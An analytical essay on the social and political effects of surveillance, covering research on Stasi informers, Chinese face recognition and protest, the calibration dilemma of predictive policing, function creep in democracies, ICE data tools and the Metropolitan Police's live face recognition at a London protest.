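Evidence from East Germany covers a much longer period. The Stasi had far more informers in some counties than in others, so researchers can examine whether people from heavily watched areas were still different after the regime collapsed. A simple comparison would mislead if the Stasi placed more informers in counties that were already unusual. Lichter and colleagues addressed this by using differences in surveillance between districts. Almost all policy came from Berlin, but each district's Stasi office decided how to watch its territory. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore have the same laws and economic policy but different numbers of informers.

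The researchers compared such pairs of counties. Because something about a particular county might have attracted informers, they also used an instrument, a variable that predicts the number of informers but should affect people's later lives only through that number. Their instrument was the average density of informers in the rest of the county's district, which isolates the part of the difference that came from how zealous the district office was overall. They then used a long-running household survey to follow East Germans from 1990 onward, assigning each person to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved.

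The table gives the effect of one standard deviation more spying, which is about 1.4 informers per thousand residents on top of an average of 3.8.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Political interest | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
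| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income from work | 84 euros lower |

These amounts come from the 2019 working paper. The abstract of the version published in 2021 reports lower trust and income, more unemployment and less self-employment, but gives no amounts. ZEW's *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, a press release from one researcher's institute, repeats the 84 euros but says that people from heavily watched counties spent five more days a month out of work. "A month" looks like a slip for "a year", since 1.4 per cent of a year is about five days.

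Political interest was already lower just after reunification, while the gaps in income and employment appeared by the mid-1990s. This order fits the researchers' explanation that surveillance damaged trust and civic life, which then hurt people in a market economy. The effects shrank in the 2000s and were smaller among the children of those first interviewed.

The result depends heavily on the study's design. In the raw data, people from heavily spied-on counties trusted strangers slightly more, and the negative effect becomes clear only after Lichter and colleagues compare neighbouring counties and adjust for other differences. They think the Stasi may have concentrated on places that already had more civic life. That is reasonable, but studies of this kind have a poor reputation. Pepinsky (2020), in *Historical Persistence and Nazi Legacies in Contemporary Germany*, cites work by Morgan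 Kelly showing that many strong links between historical events and modern attitudes arise because nearby places resemble each other. Lichter and colleagues ran several checks on their statistical inference, and most of their findings held, though the one on self-employment became weaker.

Some of the damage also fell on people whom the Stasi punished outside the courts. The Stasi could keep students out of university and get workers dismissed, and the researchers found that differences in education were a main driver of the economic effects. Adjusting for political arrests barely changed the results, but that adjustment does not account for lost university places. The 84 euros is therefore not a clean estimate of what surveillance costs people who are otherwise left alone.

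*Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)* (D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber, 2022) used a similar border comparison and the same household survey but reached a partly different conclusion. It found no significant effect on income or university education, and no link with trust, but it did find that spying increased conformity. One standard deviation more spying made people 3.7 percentage points less likely to report far-left or far-right views and 3.2 points less likely to have a non-mortgage loan, which many Germans disapprove of. The two teams' findings on migration also conflict. D'Acunto and colleagues found that heavily watched counties lost fewer people after 1989, while IZA's *The long shadow of Stasi spying*, a summary of a 2015 version of the Lichter study, reported larger population losses there.

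The Stasi has been gone for decades, so fear of its punishments can't easily explain these habits, which supports Penney's theory. But D'Acunto and colleagues tested many outcomes and counted some odd ones as conformity, including not becoming vegetarian. In *Surveillance and Self-Control* (2023), Cobb-Clark, Dahmann and colleagues found that East Germans have more self-control than West Germans and suggested surveillance as a possible reason. If so, surveillance may also have taught people a useful trait.

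None of these figures can be applied directly to cameras and software, because Stasi informers were friends and colleagues, which gave people a reason to distrust those around them. A camera gives them less reason to suspect their neighbours, though it may make them just as careful about what they do in public. The comparisons are also between more and less spying inside a police state, so they can't show what the Stasi did to the country as a whole.

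### Would perfect enforcement stop laws from changing?

If surveillance makes people conform, it might also keep a society's views from changing. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, a 2026 essay that draws on Penney's book, describes hypothetical systems that detect every breach of every rule and fine the offender at once. Its examples of the kind of social change that could be lost are the acceptance of same-sex relationships and of recreational marijuana. People first regarded both as immoral and illegal, then as moral but illegal, and finally as moral and legal. To reach the middle stage, some people had to break the law and let others see that little harm resulted. If the state had caught all of them immediately, the public would have had much less chance to learn this, and the essay concludes that social progress "becomes impossible".

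D'Acunto and colleagues provide some evidence for the mechanism. They found that people from heavily watched counties were more worried about immigration and the enlargement of the European Union, and thought less well of the euro. These findings concern attitudes, not failed reforms, and it is an overstatement to call reform impossible. People can argue for changing a law without breaking it, and they can look at places where the law is already different. An American state considering legal marijuana, for example, can study neighbours that already allow it. Perfect enforcement would remove that evidence only if every jurisdiction had the same law.

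Strict enforcement can even speed up repeal. Many people tolerate a silly law because the police rarely apply it, and would object if they were fined every time they crossed an empty road. Such objections can lead to repeal when most voters break the rule, as with jaywalking, but are much less likely to when the law affects a small and unpopular group, because the majority never feels the penalty and its members may be too frightened to make themselves known. The argument about perfect enforcement is therefore much more convincing for same-sex relationships than for traffic rules, with marijuana somewhere in between.

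Not every unpunished offence helps to improve the law. Shoplifting and domestic violence don't show that a law should change, and better enforcement would protect the victims. The argument is a reason to be careful about automatic penalties for acts that harm nobody else, but not to let some crimes of every kind go unsolved.

Rulers can also introduce reforms themselves. East Germany stopped punishing sex between adult men in 1968, a year before West Germany, despite having one of the densest surveillance networks in history. A heavily watched society can still relax its laws, but only if its rulers are willing. East Germany did not hold a free election until 1990, after its people had protested in the streets.

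## Does surveillance keep authoritarian governments in power?

Surveillance probably helps authoritarian governments prevent protests, but there is much less evidence that it keeps them in power for longer. Most of the detailed research comes from China, where local governments installed similar systems at different times, so researchers can compare places that had them with places that did not. The main argument against expecting too much of these systems is that organisers are so rare that a search of a whole population will mostly flag people who are not organisers.

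### What rulers don't know

When rulers punish dissent, people have a reason to hide it, so the rulers can't easily tell who opposes them or how strongly. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) calls this a "vertical" information problem. Citizens have a separate "horizontal" problem, which is that they find it hard to organise because they don't know how many others share their views.

Xu's theory divides opponents into radicals, who organise protests, and moderates, who might join one. A protest that threatens the regime needs both. If the government can't tell who the radicals are, it can still keep moderates at home by providing things everyone values, such as hospitals and pensions. Radicals cost more to buy off, and they might take the money and protest anyway. Once surveillance identifies them, the government can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

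Suppose it costs $1 million a year in benefits to keep a county's moderates content, the county has 100 radicals, and each arrest costs $2,000. If the police have to arrest ten people to catch one radical, catching all 100 costs $2 million, so benefits are cheaper. If surveillance lets them catch one radical for every two arrests, the cost falls to $400,000 and arrests become cheaper.

The theory is meant for stable dictatorships that don't depend on income from oil or similar sources. It conflicts with a more hopeful view that rulers who know what people want will adjust their policies accordingly. Xu accepts that the Chinese government may make some such adjustments, but expects surveillance of individuals to leave citizens worse off overall.

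### Arrests and welfare in Chinese counties

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a national surveillance system for the Chinese police. Its first phase connected population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Some areas finished this phase by 2005 and others later. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012.

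The method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in counties that had completed a system and subtracts the change over the same years in counties that had not. This removes nationwide trends and permanent differences between counties. It isolates the effect of surveillance only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. For arrests and security spending, Xu therefore also ran a model that adjusts for each county's figure in the previous year, and treated the two results as upper and lower bounds.

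| Outcome | Difference where the system was complete |
|---|---|
| Local spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 3.6 to 11.6 per cent higher |
| New political prisoners per county per year | 0.08 to 0.10 more, against an average of 0.13 |
| Welfare spending per county | about 31 million yuan lower |
| Agricultural spending per county | about 10 million yuan lower |
| Hospital beds | 2.4 per cent fewer |

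The last three rows show slower growth than in other counties, not necessarily cuts. The shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60 per cent larger than the extra money for security, so officials didn't simply move funds from one budget to the other.

The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on benefits. Before the last and largest group of camera systems was completed in 2012, the number of political prisoners had followed almost the same path in pilot counties as in others. The result also holds when Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where arrests are most common, are excluded. On benefits, Xu found no significant change in education spending, welfare centres or pupil numbers. Xu takes lower harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops as a sign that officials did less for farmers, but harvests might have been lower because pilot counties were losing farmland to growing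 cities.

By 2017 the gap in arrests had closed. The police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, which would mean the system had succeeded, or dissidents may have learned to hide, which would mean it had stopped working. Xu mentions both possibilities but had no data to decide between them. The study also measures what the government did to its opponents, not whether people protested less as a result.

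### Face recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make face recognition systems. The episodes came from a database that extracts events from news reports.

Local police bought more face recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after an episode of unrest. A year after buying face recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Officials evidently believed the technology worked. But because unrest leads to purchases, places with more face recognition could also have more unrest even if the technology was reducing it, so simply comparing places would be misleading.

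The researchers used the weather to get around this. Weather can cause hardship or make it harder to gather in the street, and the police can't control it. A program searched 18 weather measurements, and combinations of them, for patterns that predicted local unrest on days when unrest also occurred elsewhere in China. Thunder on such days was among the strongest predictors. Beraja and colleagues then examined whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more face recognition.

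An increase of one standard deviation in earlier purchases weakened the link between weather and unrest by about a quarter. For example, if the weather would normally bring four extra incidents, it would bring three after such an increase. A similar increase in face recognition and cameras together weakened the link by at least half, while cameras alone made no difference.

Unlike the weather, the purchases were a choice, so police forces that bought face recognition might also have been better at preventing unrest in other ways. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at similar technology bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies. Its effect was much smaller and could not be distinguished from zero, although the margins of error around the estimates for police and for other public bodies overlap. The main result is only borderline significant in its simplest version and becomes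 clearer after adjusting for local population. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, but the pattern was similar for all three.

The study also found that in the two years after a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the firm became roughly three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest therefore led to purchases, the purchases helped companies develop more software, and the technology made later unrest less likely. This is better evidence for the kind of feedback loop Kilian described than the examples in that scheme.

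Beraja and colleagues claim that some of the Chinese state's coercive capacity comes from AI, but not that the country's stability is "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)". China also has a very large police force, a censored press and a ruling party with members in every neighbourhood.

The 2026 conference paper *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* found a similar pattern in a larger set of 136,330 protest events. The researchers used computer vision to locate cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared the results with each city's face recognition purchases. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, but camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Cameras did seem to move protests a short distance, with fewer within 200 metres in the most heavily watched places, possibly slightly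 more between 200 and 400 metres away, and no difference beyond that.

The result for whole cities is only an association, because cities choose whether to buy face recognition. A city that buys it may also have more police or stricter censors, and either could explain why it has fewer protests. It might also have bought the system after an unusually turbulent year, in which case protests would probably have fallen anyway. Still, both studies found little effect from cameras alone, as one would expect if footage is of little use unless the people in it can be identified.

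### From fewer protests to longer rule

Preventing protests should help a government survive, but researchers have had trouble measuring by how much. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compared the use of digital repression, which includes censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation as well as surveillance, in dictatorships around the world. Regimes that used more of it faced a lower risk of protest. They also relied more on torture and imprisonment, which suggests that digital tools complement violence rather than replace it. These regimes tended to last longer too, but the difference was small and not statistically significant.

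This may be partly because regimes rarely fall. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 dictatorships with little surveillance each have a 4 per cent chance of falling in a given year, and 40 with a lot of it each have a 3 per cent chance. Over ten years, about 13 of the first group and 10 or 11 of the second would fall on average, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance. The finding is therefore compatible both with surveillance making regimes noticeably more durable and with it making no difference.

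Trends over time don't answer the question either. Protests that led to regime change were most common between 1980 and 2011, according to allAfrica's *Mass Protests That Led to Regime Change Had Their Heyday* (2026). Their decline coincides with the spread of digital surveillance, but much else changed in those years. In China, however, recorded dissent has kept rising while surveillance has grown, as Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. They argue that software can't remove the causes of protest, such as unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water. They also accept that there might have been even more protests without surveillance, and a march over unpaid wages is much less dangerous to the Chinese government than one against the ruling party.

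Other governments can now buy these tools. Frantz and colleagues write that by 2020 the Chinese company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes, and that private Israeli firms had reportedly sold spyware to governments including those of Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Nicaragua. Carrozza and colleagues think the exports matter most in semi-democratic and hybrid regimes, which can buy in a few years what China took decades to build. But they also describe how much the Chinese system depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police. A government without such a network might get much less from the same equipment.

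*How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Dergacheva, 2026) warns that AI could let authoritarian regimes suppress any protest. The Chinese results don't support so strong a claim, since even in China face recognition weakened one trigger of unrest by only a quarter.

### The calibration dilemma

Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, a score above which the police treat someone as a risk. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better technology cannot remove it.

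The dilemma is severe because organisers are rare. In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, 10,000 would organise protests. With a low threshold, the system detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. With a high threshold, it detects 50 per cent and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent.

| Threshold | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
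| Low | 9,000 | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| High | 5,000 | 5,000 | 99,990 |

A false alarm rate of 1 per cent among almost 100 million people means almost 1 million false alarms. With the low threshold, the police would have to investigate about 112 people for each organiser they found. With the high threshold, they would investigate only 21 but miss half of the organisers.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons to doubt such predictions. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, for example by leaving their phones at home or talking in code. Officials also distort the data, under-reporting trouble when their superiors want stability and exaggerating it when their superiors want vigilance. Rulers may then trust figures that look precise but contain very little information.

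Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's pandemic "health code", an app that rated people green, yellow or red and could stop those with a red code from travelling. It put people in quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from protesting about a banking scandal. That November, demonstrators in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against lockdowns and censorship, and on 7 December the government abruptly eased the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which a regime tightens control until it provokes a backlash, then suddenly relaxes. The economic cost of the lockdowns was also mounting, so it is hard to know how much the app's errors contributed to the reversal. The government punished some of the protesters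 afterwards and stayed in power.

The arithmetic is correct, but more computing can reduce the false alarm rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they conclude that no amount of processing power can change the result. Suppose a second, more thorough check cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged with the low threshold and kept 90 per cent of the organisers. The list would shrink to about 10,000 innocent people and 8,100 organisers, so nearly half of the names would be correct. This is optimistic, because it assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, and an innocent person flagged by one program may well be flagged by the next. Still, a government can use an imperfect list if it is short enough for its police to work through.

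### When the police already have the names

A government can often identify people who have already protested, without having to predict who will. Everyone in a photograph of a march was there, so the only possible error is matching a face to the wrong name. Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI is good at recognising known individuals in controlled settings, and criticise only systems that search the whole population for future troublemakers.

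Such lists can be useful to a government even without AI. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and circulated them through the bureaucracy in a simple computer program. Xu cites research which found that the people identified then lost 5 per cent of their earnings, and that their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

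A list of past protesters does not include newcomers, who may make up most of a sudden uprising. The list can still be valuable to the police because it identifies experienced organisers, who are most able to turn a grievance into a march. If the police detain these organisers before a sensitive anniversary, newcomers have nobody to lead them.

False alarms also matter less when the penalty is mild. If a government imprisoned the million innocent people in the example, it would need enormous prisons and enrage their families. If it only stopped them from travelling to the capital for a week, many would be annoyed but few would risk prison over it, and some might never learn why their ticket was refused. The government could then use the low threshold and miss only a tenth of the organisers. Xu adds that this quieter repression gives people less reason to hide their views, so it does less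 damage to the government's information.

Even mild penalties can provoke opposition, as the Henan depositors showed, because people who have lost their savings are unlikely to accept a red code quietly. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two survey experiments in China, each with over 1,000 internet users. People told that the state uses surveillance to monitor citizens or repress dissidents supported it less than people told only about its benefits. Support fell most for smartphone monitoring, while cameras remained broadly acceptable. Disapproving in a survey is very different from protesting, but the results suggest why a government might keep its penalties inconspicuous.

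How much a false alarm harms the government also depends on who suffers it. In Xinjiang, the authorities sent people to camps based on crude rules, and the minority they targeted had little power to impose consequences for the mistakes. The calibration dilemma constrains a government more when the errors fall on people whose cooperation it needs.

### Regimes that fell despite surveillance

East Germany collapsed within a few months despite the Stasi's informers. In the summer and autumn of 1989, tens of thousands of its citizens left through Hungary, which had opened its border with Austria. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces, though ready to act, let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Soviet Union had sent tanks to crush an uprising in 1953 but would not do so again. The Stasi had files on many of the opposition's leading figures,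 but they were of little use once the government was unwilling to order a massacre and had no ally to carry one out.

Syria's government fell in a different way. Xu lists it among the regimes that used many digital tools to spy on their citizens, and it also had several feared intelligence agencies. In late 2024, rebels advanced from the north-west, which the government did not control, and took Damascus in less than two weeks. Many soldiers abandoned their posts. Russia and Iran had rescued President Bashar al-Assad earlier in the civil war but did not do so again. Surveillance can help a government find opponents among the people it rules, but it can't stop an army that comes from outside the area the government controls, or make conscripts fight.

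These cases show that even extensive surveillance doesn't guarantee a regime's survival, at least with the technology those governments had. Surveillance may still have helped. East Germany lasted 40 years and the Assad family ruled for more than 50, and either regime might have fallen sooner without its informers. A list of collapsed regimes also leaves out those that surveillance may have helped to save. The cases don't settle whether newer systems could make a regime permanent.

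Iran is a more recent test, because its government had installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, many women kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces. The Wall Street Journal's *The 48 Hours When Iran's Future Hung in the Balance* (2026) reports that the uprising came close to succeeding. The regime survived by killing far more protesters than died at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras had not prevented the uprising, but Iran's forces, unlike East Germany's in 1989, were willing to shoot protesters.

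RFE/RL's *Sanctions, War, Isolation* (2026) attributes the regime's survival to entrenched networks of power and a fractured opposition. Surveillance may have helped keep the opposition fractured, but its effect would be hard to separate from the effects of prison, exile and disagreements within the opposition.

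## How do democracies come to build the same systems?

Democracies mostly build large surveillance systems in small, lawful steps, each with its own justification. The police buy a system to catch people wanted for serious crimes. Other agencies ask for access because they have serious cases too. Officials start using it for lesser offences. This is an example of function creep, the use of a system or dataset for purposes beyond the one that justified it. To save time, someone links its records to other databases. Eventually a government with different aims may take office and find the whole system ready to use. People disagree about how much this matters, because such a government would still face courts and elections.

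### Why each step looks reasonable

Once a system exists, adding another use costs very little. Suppose a city pays £10 million for cameras to find murder suspects, and using them to find people with unpaid fines as well would cost another £50,000. Nobody would have spent £10 million on chasing fines, but if the cameras recover more than £50,000, the extension pays for itself. The same reasoning supports each further use, so the city can end up with a system that can find anybody for any reason without anyone having to decide whether it should have one.

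Judges can also assess each intrusion separately. In 2020 the Court of Appeal concluded that live face recognition in South Wales had a negligible effect on the privacy of a passer-by whom the police weren't looking for. The number of other people who experienced the same effect did not give it more weight. Holgate and Farbey described this as "a matter of judgment not multiplication" in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), a later London case. That approach suits a claim about one person's rights, but it leaves out how much more the police can now find out about everyone.

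Moscow's system for paying metro fares became a tool for political policing through function creep. The city presented Sfera, which lets passengers pay with their faces, as a modernisation. By 2022 the police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, according to Sania and colleagues. Officers also arrested former protesters shortly before major holidays, when nobody had yet planned a protest. The case shows how little a system's original purpose restricts its later use, but Russia was already an autocracy, so it doesn't show that a democracy would do the same.

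### The turnkey argument

According to the turnkey argument, surveillance capacity outlives the intentions of the people who built it. Edward Snowden warned in 2013 of "turnkey tyranny", in which a new government would only have to start using the systems already in place. In an older example, Dutch officials before the Second World War built a thorough population register that recorded people's religion. The German occupiers used it to find Jews.

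The longer a system stays in use, the more likely it is that a government willing to abuse it will take office. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of this is 2 per cent each year. Over 30 years the chance is about 45 per cent, but a council deciding whether to buy cameras can easily dismiss the yearly figure.

In *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, David Karpa describes a "ratchet effect", an idea he developed with Michael Rochlitz. In countries that swing between softer and harder forms of authoritarian rule, a working surveillance system makes it easier to move to the harder form. It also makes returning more difficult, because the government can use the system to intimidate protesters. Data is especially hard to take back, since nobody can make an agency forget what it has already copied.

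The counter-argument is that law and elections determine outcomes far more than surveillance capacity does. Ball acknowledges that London has had cameras everywhere for years and that life there has gone on largely unchanged. Many twentieth-century governments that ignored courts and canceled elections did enormous harm without face recognition. As long as a government respects courts and elections, they limit what it can do with the cameras it inherits. A legislature can also cut a system's budget or order officials to delete its data. On this view, refusing useful tools leaves more crimes unsolved and provides very little protection, so it would be better to strengthen the courts.

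London's experience is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Ball's explanation is that nobody watched most of the recordings, and software can now watch them. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that liberal rights survive for now thanks to "the good fortune of incompetence".

Elections can check surveillance only if voters object to it. In late 2022, Karpa and Rochlitz surveyed 1,000 Americans about a hypothetical platform that combined face recognition, video and government databases. Among those told that it could identify people at an unauthorised protest, about 41 per cent approved, the lowest share in the five countries studied. Approval was 33 per cent among people under 30 and 51 per cent among those over 60. Liberals and conservatives approved at similar rates, perhaps because each group imagined the other's protests.

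The turnkey argument is most convincing when applied to a government that wants to escape its constraints but hasn't yet managed to. If that government had to install the cameras and join the databases first, judges, journalists and the opposition would have time to respond, but they lose that time if it inherits a finished system.

### Six systems compared

Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems and found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies. Their findings give some idea of where the safeguards fail. A system qualified if there was credible evidence that it used machine learning or similar statistics, and if it served surveillance, predictive policing or information control. They also wanted a range of political regimes, classified using two well-known democracy indexes, and enough public information in English.

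They followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, technical development, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state.

| System | Official purpose | Enabling features |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras, United States | Public safety | Links to national databases, some out of date; private owners with weak oversight; vague search logs |
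| Live face recognition vans, United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Wide discretion for operators; inconsistent procedures |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender, Israel (used in Gaza) | Identifying militants | Loose definition of a target; 10 per cent error rate; hurried checks |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Security | Joined administrative records; arbitrary signs of suspicion; ethnic targeting |
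| Sfera, Moscow | Paying metro fares | Access to administrative databases; legal exemption for the police |

Human review didn't necessarily protect anyone. The Israeli military says analysts verify that each target Lavender identifies meets the legal criteria, but investigative reports describe analysts spending about 20 seconds confirming that the target was male.

Only Amsterdam formally dismantled its system, SlimmeCheck. Officials had run a pilot and a series of bias audits, so they could show that it performed worse than the existing process. Sania and colleagues therefore recommend that governments decide what would count as failure before a pilot begins, which makes it easier to withdraw without embarrassment.

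Their most distinctive finding concerns fragmented systems such as Flock's network of number-plate cameras, which no single authority could shut down. The cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and the data belongs to the customers, who include police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations. Informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state limits on number-plate data. Officers have to log a reason for each search, but many write reasons too vague for auditors to judge whether the search was proper. Flock can't detect abuse by its users either, so each party can answer at most for its own part.

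However, this finding is based on one system, and the comparison leaves out an advantage of fragmentation. Unlike a district in Xinjiang, which can't leave the regional platform, an American city can cancel its own contract with Flock.

The researchers chose only six cases and recorded only features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving protective ones for later work. Their results therefore don't show that regime type makes little difference. Amsterdam abandoned its experiment, while authorities in Xinjiang sent people to camps. The researchers count Lavender as a democracy's system, but the people it targets in Gaza cannot vote in Israeli elections. The British evidence comes partly from a University of Essex study of trials that ended in 2019, and London's police have since replaced their policy.

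Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) covers a much wider range, including face recognition, phone data extraction, spyware and social media monitoring. Its spyware chapter includes Poland, Greece and the US immigration service alongside Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Privacy International is a campaign group and selects cases to illustrate abuse, so the report is better evidence of how widely the problem occurs than of how often.

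### Immigration enforcement in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) combines face recognition with records that people gave to other organisations for other purposes. According to Karpa, agents scan people's faces in the field with a phone app. Another app, Elite, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, draws on records of 79 million Americans in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Elite supplies health records, addresses and photographs that help agents decide where to raid.

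ICE has also bought two tools, Tangles and Webloc, for monitoring social media and tracking phones. The location data comes from apps, which can pass on a phone's position when they load an advert. Brokers then sell this data. A user can draw a circle around a protest on a map and see where the phones there went afterwards, including to people's homes.

The law treats location data differently depending on where the government gets it. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that investigators generally need a warrant to obtain someone's location history from a phone company. Agencies have taken the view that they don't need one for data anybody can buy, although both kinds of data can reveal the same journeys.

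ICE's job is to find and remove people who have no right to stay in the country, and a current address or a reliable face match helps with that. Karpa gives no figures for arrests or mistaken matches, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. Karpa is also a survey researcher, and this second-hand account of the tools is weaker evidence than contracts or court records would be.

*ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from a Maine case involving people who observe ICE operations. The records show how information that ICE holds about a person can pass to Customs and Border Protection, the agency that screens travellers. An entry made during one encounter could therefore affect that person at an airport much later.

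Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026), a strongly critical article, reports that ICE wants to give its face recognition to thousands of police officers. Local police deal with far more people than immigration agents do, and most of those people are citizens.

American events partly support both sides of the turnkey debate. Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports that a federal judge struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting states' unredacted voter records to compare with immigration databases. The judge said the department was relying on laws that Congress had passed to protect the right to vote, not to take it away. The law can therefore stop the government from joining two databases. The budget is a weaker check, at least for now. In 2025 Congress gave ICE $75 billion to spend by September 2029, and Karpa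 says it attached no reporting requirements or restrictions. A later Congress could take the money back only by passing a new law, which the president could veto.

### Face recognition at a London protest

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) began testing live face recognition in 2016. The cameras convert each passing face into a set of numbers and compare it with a watchlist. If the similarity is high enough, the system alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. If there is no match, the system deletes the numbers immediately.

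The legal basis was uncertain from the start. Essex researchers who observed the trials thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* by Liberty Investigates, part of the campaign group Liberty. In the 2020 South Wales case, the Court of Appeal ruled against the police because their rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. No Act of Parliament specifically governs the technology, so the Met's own policy sets many of the rules that a statute might set.

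The current policy, from September 2024, lets officers use live face recognition in three situations: in places with high crime or where missing people are likely to be, at important infrastructure or public events, and where they have specific intelligence that a wanted or vulnerable person will be present. For an event, they also need intelligence of a likely threat to public safety.

Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy in court. In February 2024 the cameras had matched Thompson with his brother, whom the police wanted over an alleged assault on Thompson. Officers doubted the match but made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

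Much of the argument concerned how far the policy limits where cameras can go. The policy divides London into hexagons about 400 metres across. A hexagon counts as a crime hotspot if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for the local police area. Officers can also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. One hexagon covers only 0.1 square kilometres, but a 300-metre margin around it adds more than 0.6. Martin Utley, a professor who gave evidence for the claimants, estimated that the hotspot rule could allow cameras in 85 per cent of the Met's territory, or 62 per cent in a later calculation.

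Holgate and Farbey found these figures unhelpful because the figures didn't account for the policy's other conditions. They ruled that the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and dismissed the challenge on 21 April 2026. The claimants had not argued that the surveillance was disproportionate, so the court didn't decide that question. Carlo had also warned in a statement that the police could later upgrade ordinary street cameras to recognise faces, but the judges refused to admit it because it had no bearing on the legal issues.

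On 16 May, 25 days after the ruling, the Met used live face recognition at a protest for the first time, at Unite the Kingdom, a march organised in the name of the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. The Metropolitan Police's briefing transcript, *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London*, cites intelligence of a likely threat to public safety, the condition the policy sets for events. It says the cameras would be in Camden, in an area marchers were likely to pass through, but not on the route or at the assembly and rally points.

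That caution was the Met's choice, since the policy allows cameras inside an event as well as nearby if a senior officer considers them proportionate. Under the policy, officers should also weigh the risk that using cameras at a protest will deter people from taking part.

About 60,000 people joined the march. Face recognition led to three arrests that day, all of people who had failed to appear in court, according to Sky News' *Police share breakdown of 43 arrests made during two rival London protests*. None of the three was linked to that march or a rival one, so none was an example of the threat that had justified the cameras. The cameras may have kept dangerous people or lawful marchers away, but the number of arrests doesn't measure either effect.

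The Met also gave officers the power to order people to remove face coverings, and they arrested three people at the rival pro-Palestinian march for refusing. No face recognition cameras were reported at that march. The two measures have separate legal bases and justifications, but if the police used them in the same place, people could no longer avoid the cameras by wearing a mask.

Facial recognition has real benefits. Officers have used it to arrest around 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). One was a convicted paedophile whom the cameras identified as he walked holding an eight-year-old girl's hand. According to Met figures quoted by Reuters, the system produced 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, and none of those alerts led to an arrest.

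The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes a six-month trial of cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London. The cameras led to 173 arrests and one false alert as 470,000 people walked past, or about one arrest for every 2,700 people. One woman arrested had been at large for more than 20 years. Crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with a year earlier, but the Met names no comparison area, so it might have fallen without the cameras. The policy also allows searches for missing people, but the announcement doesn't mention finding any.

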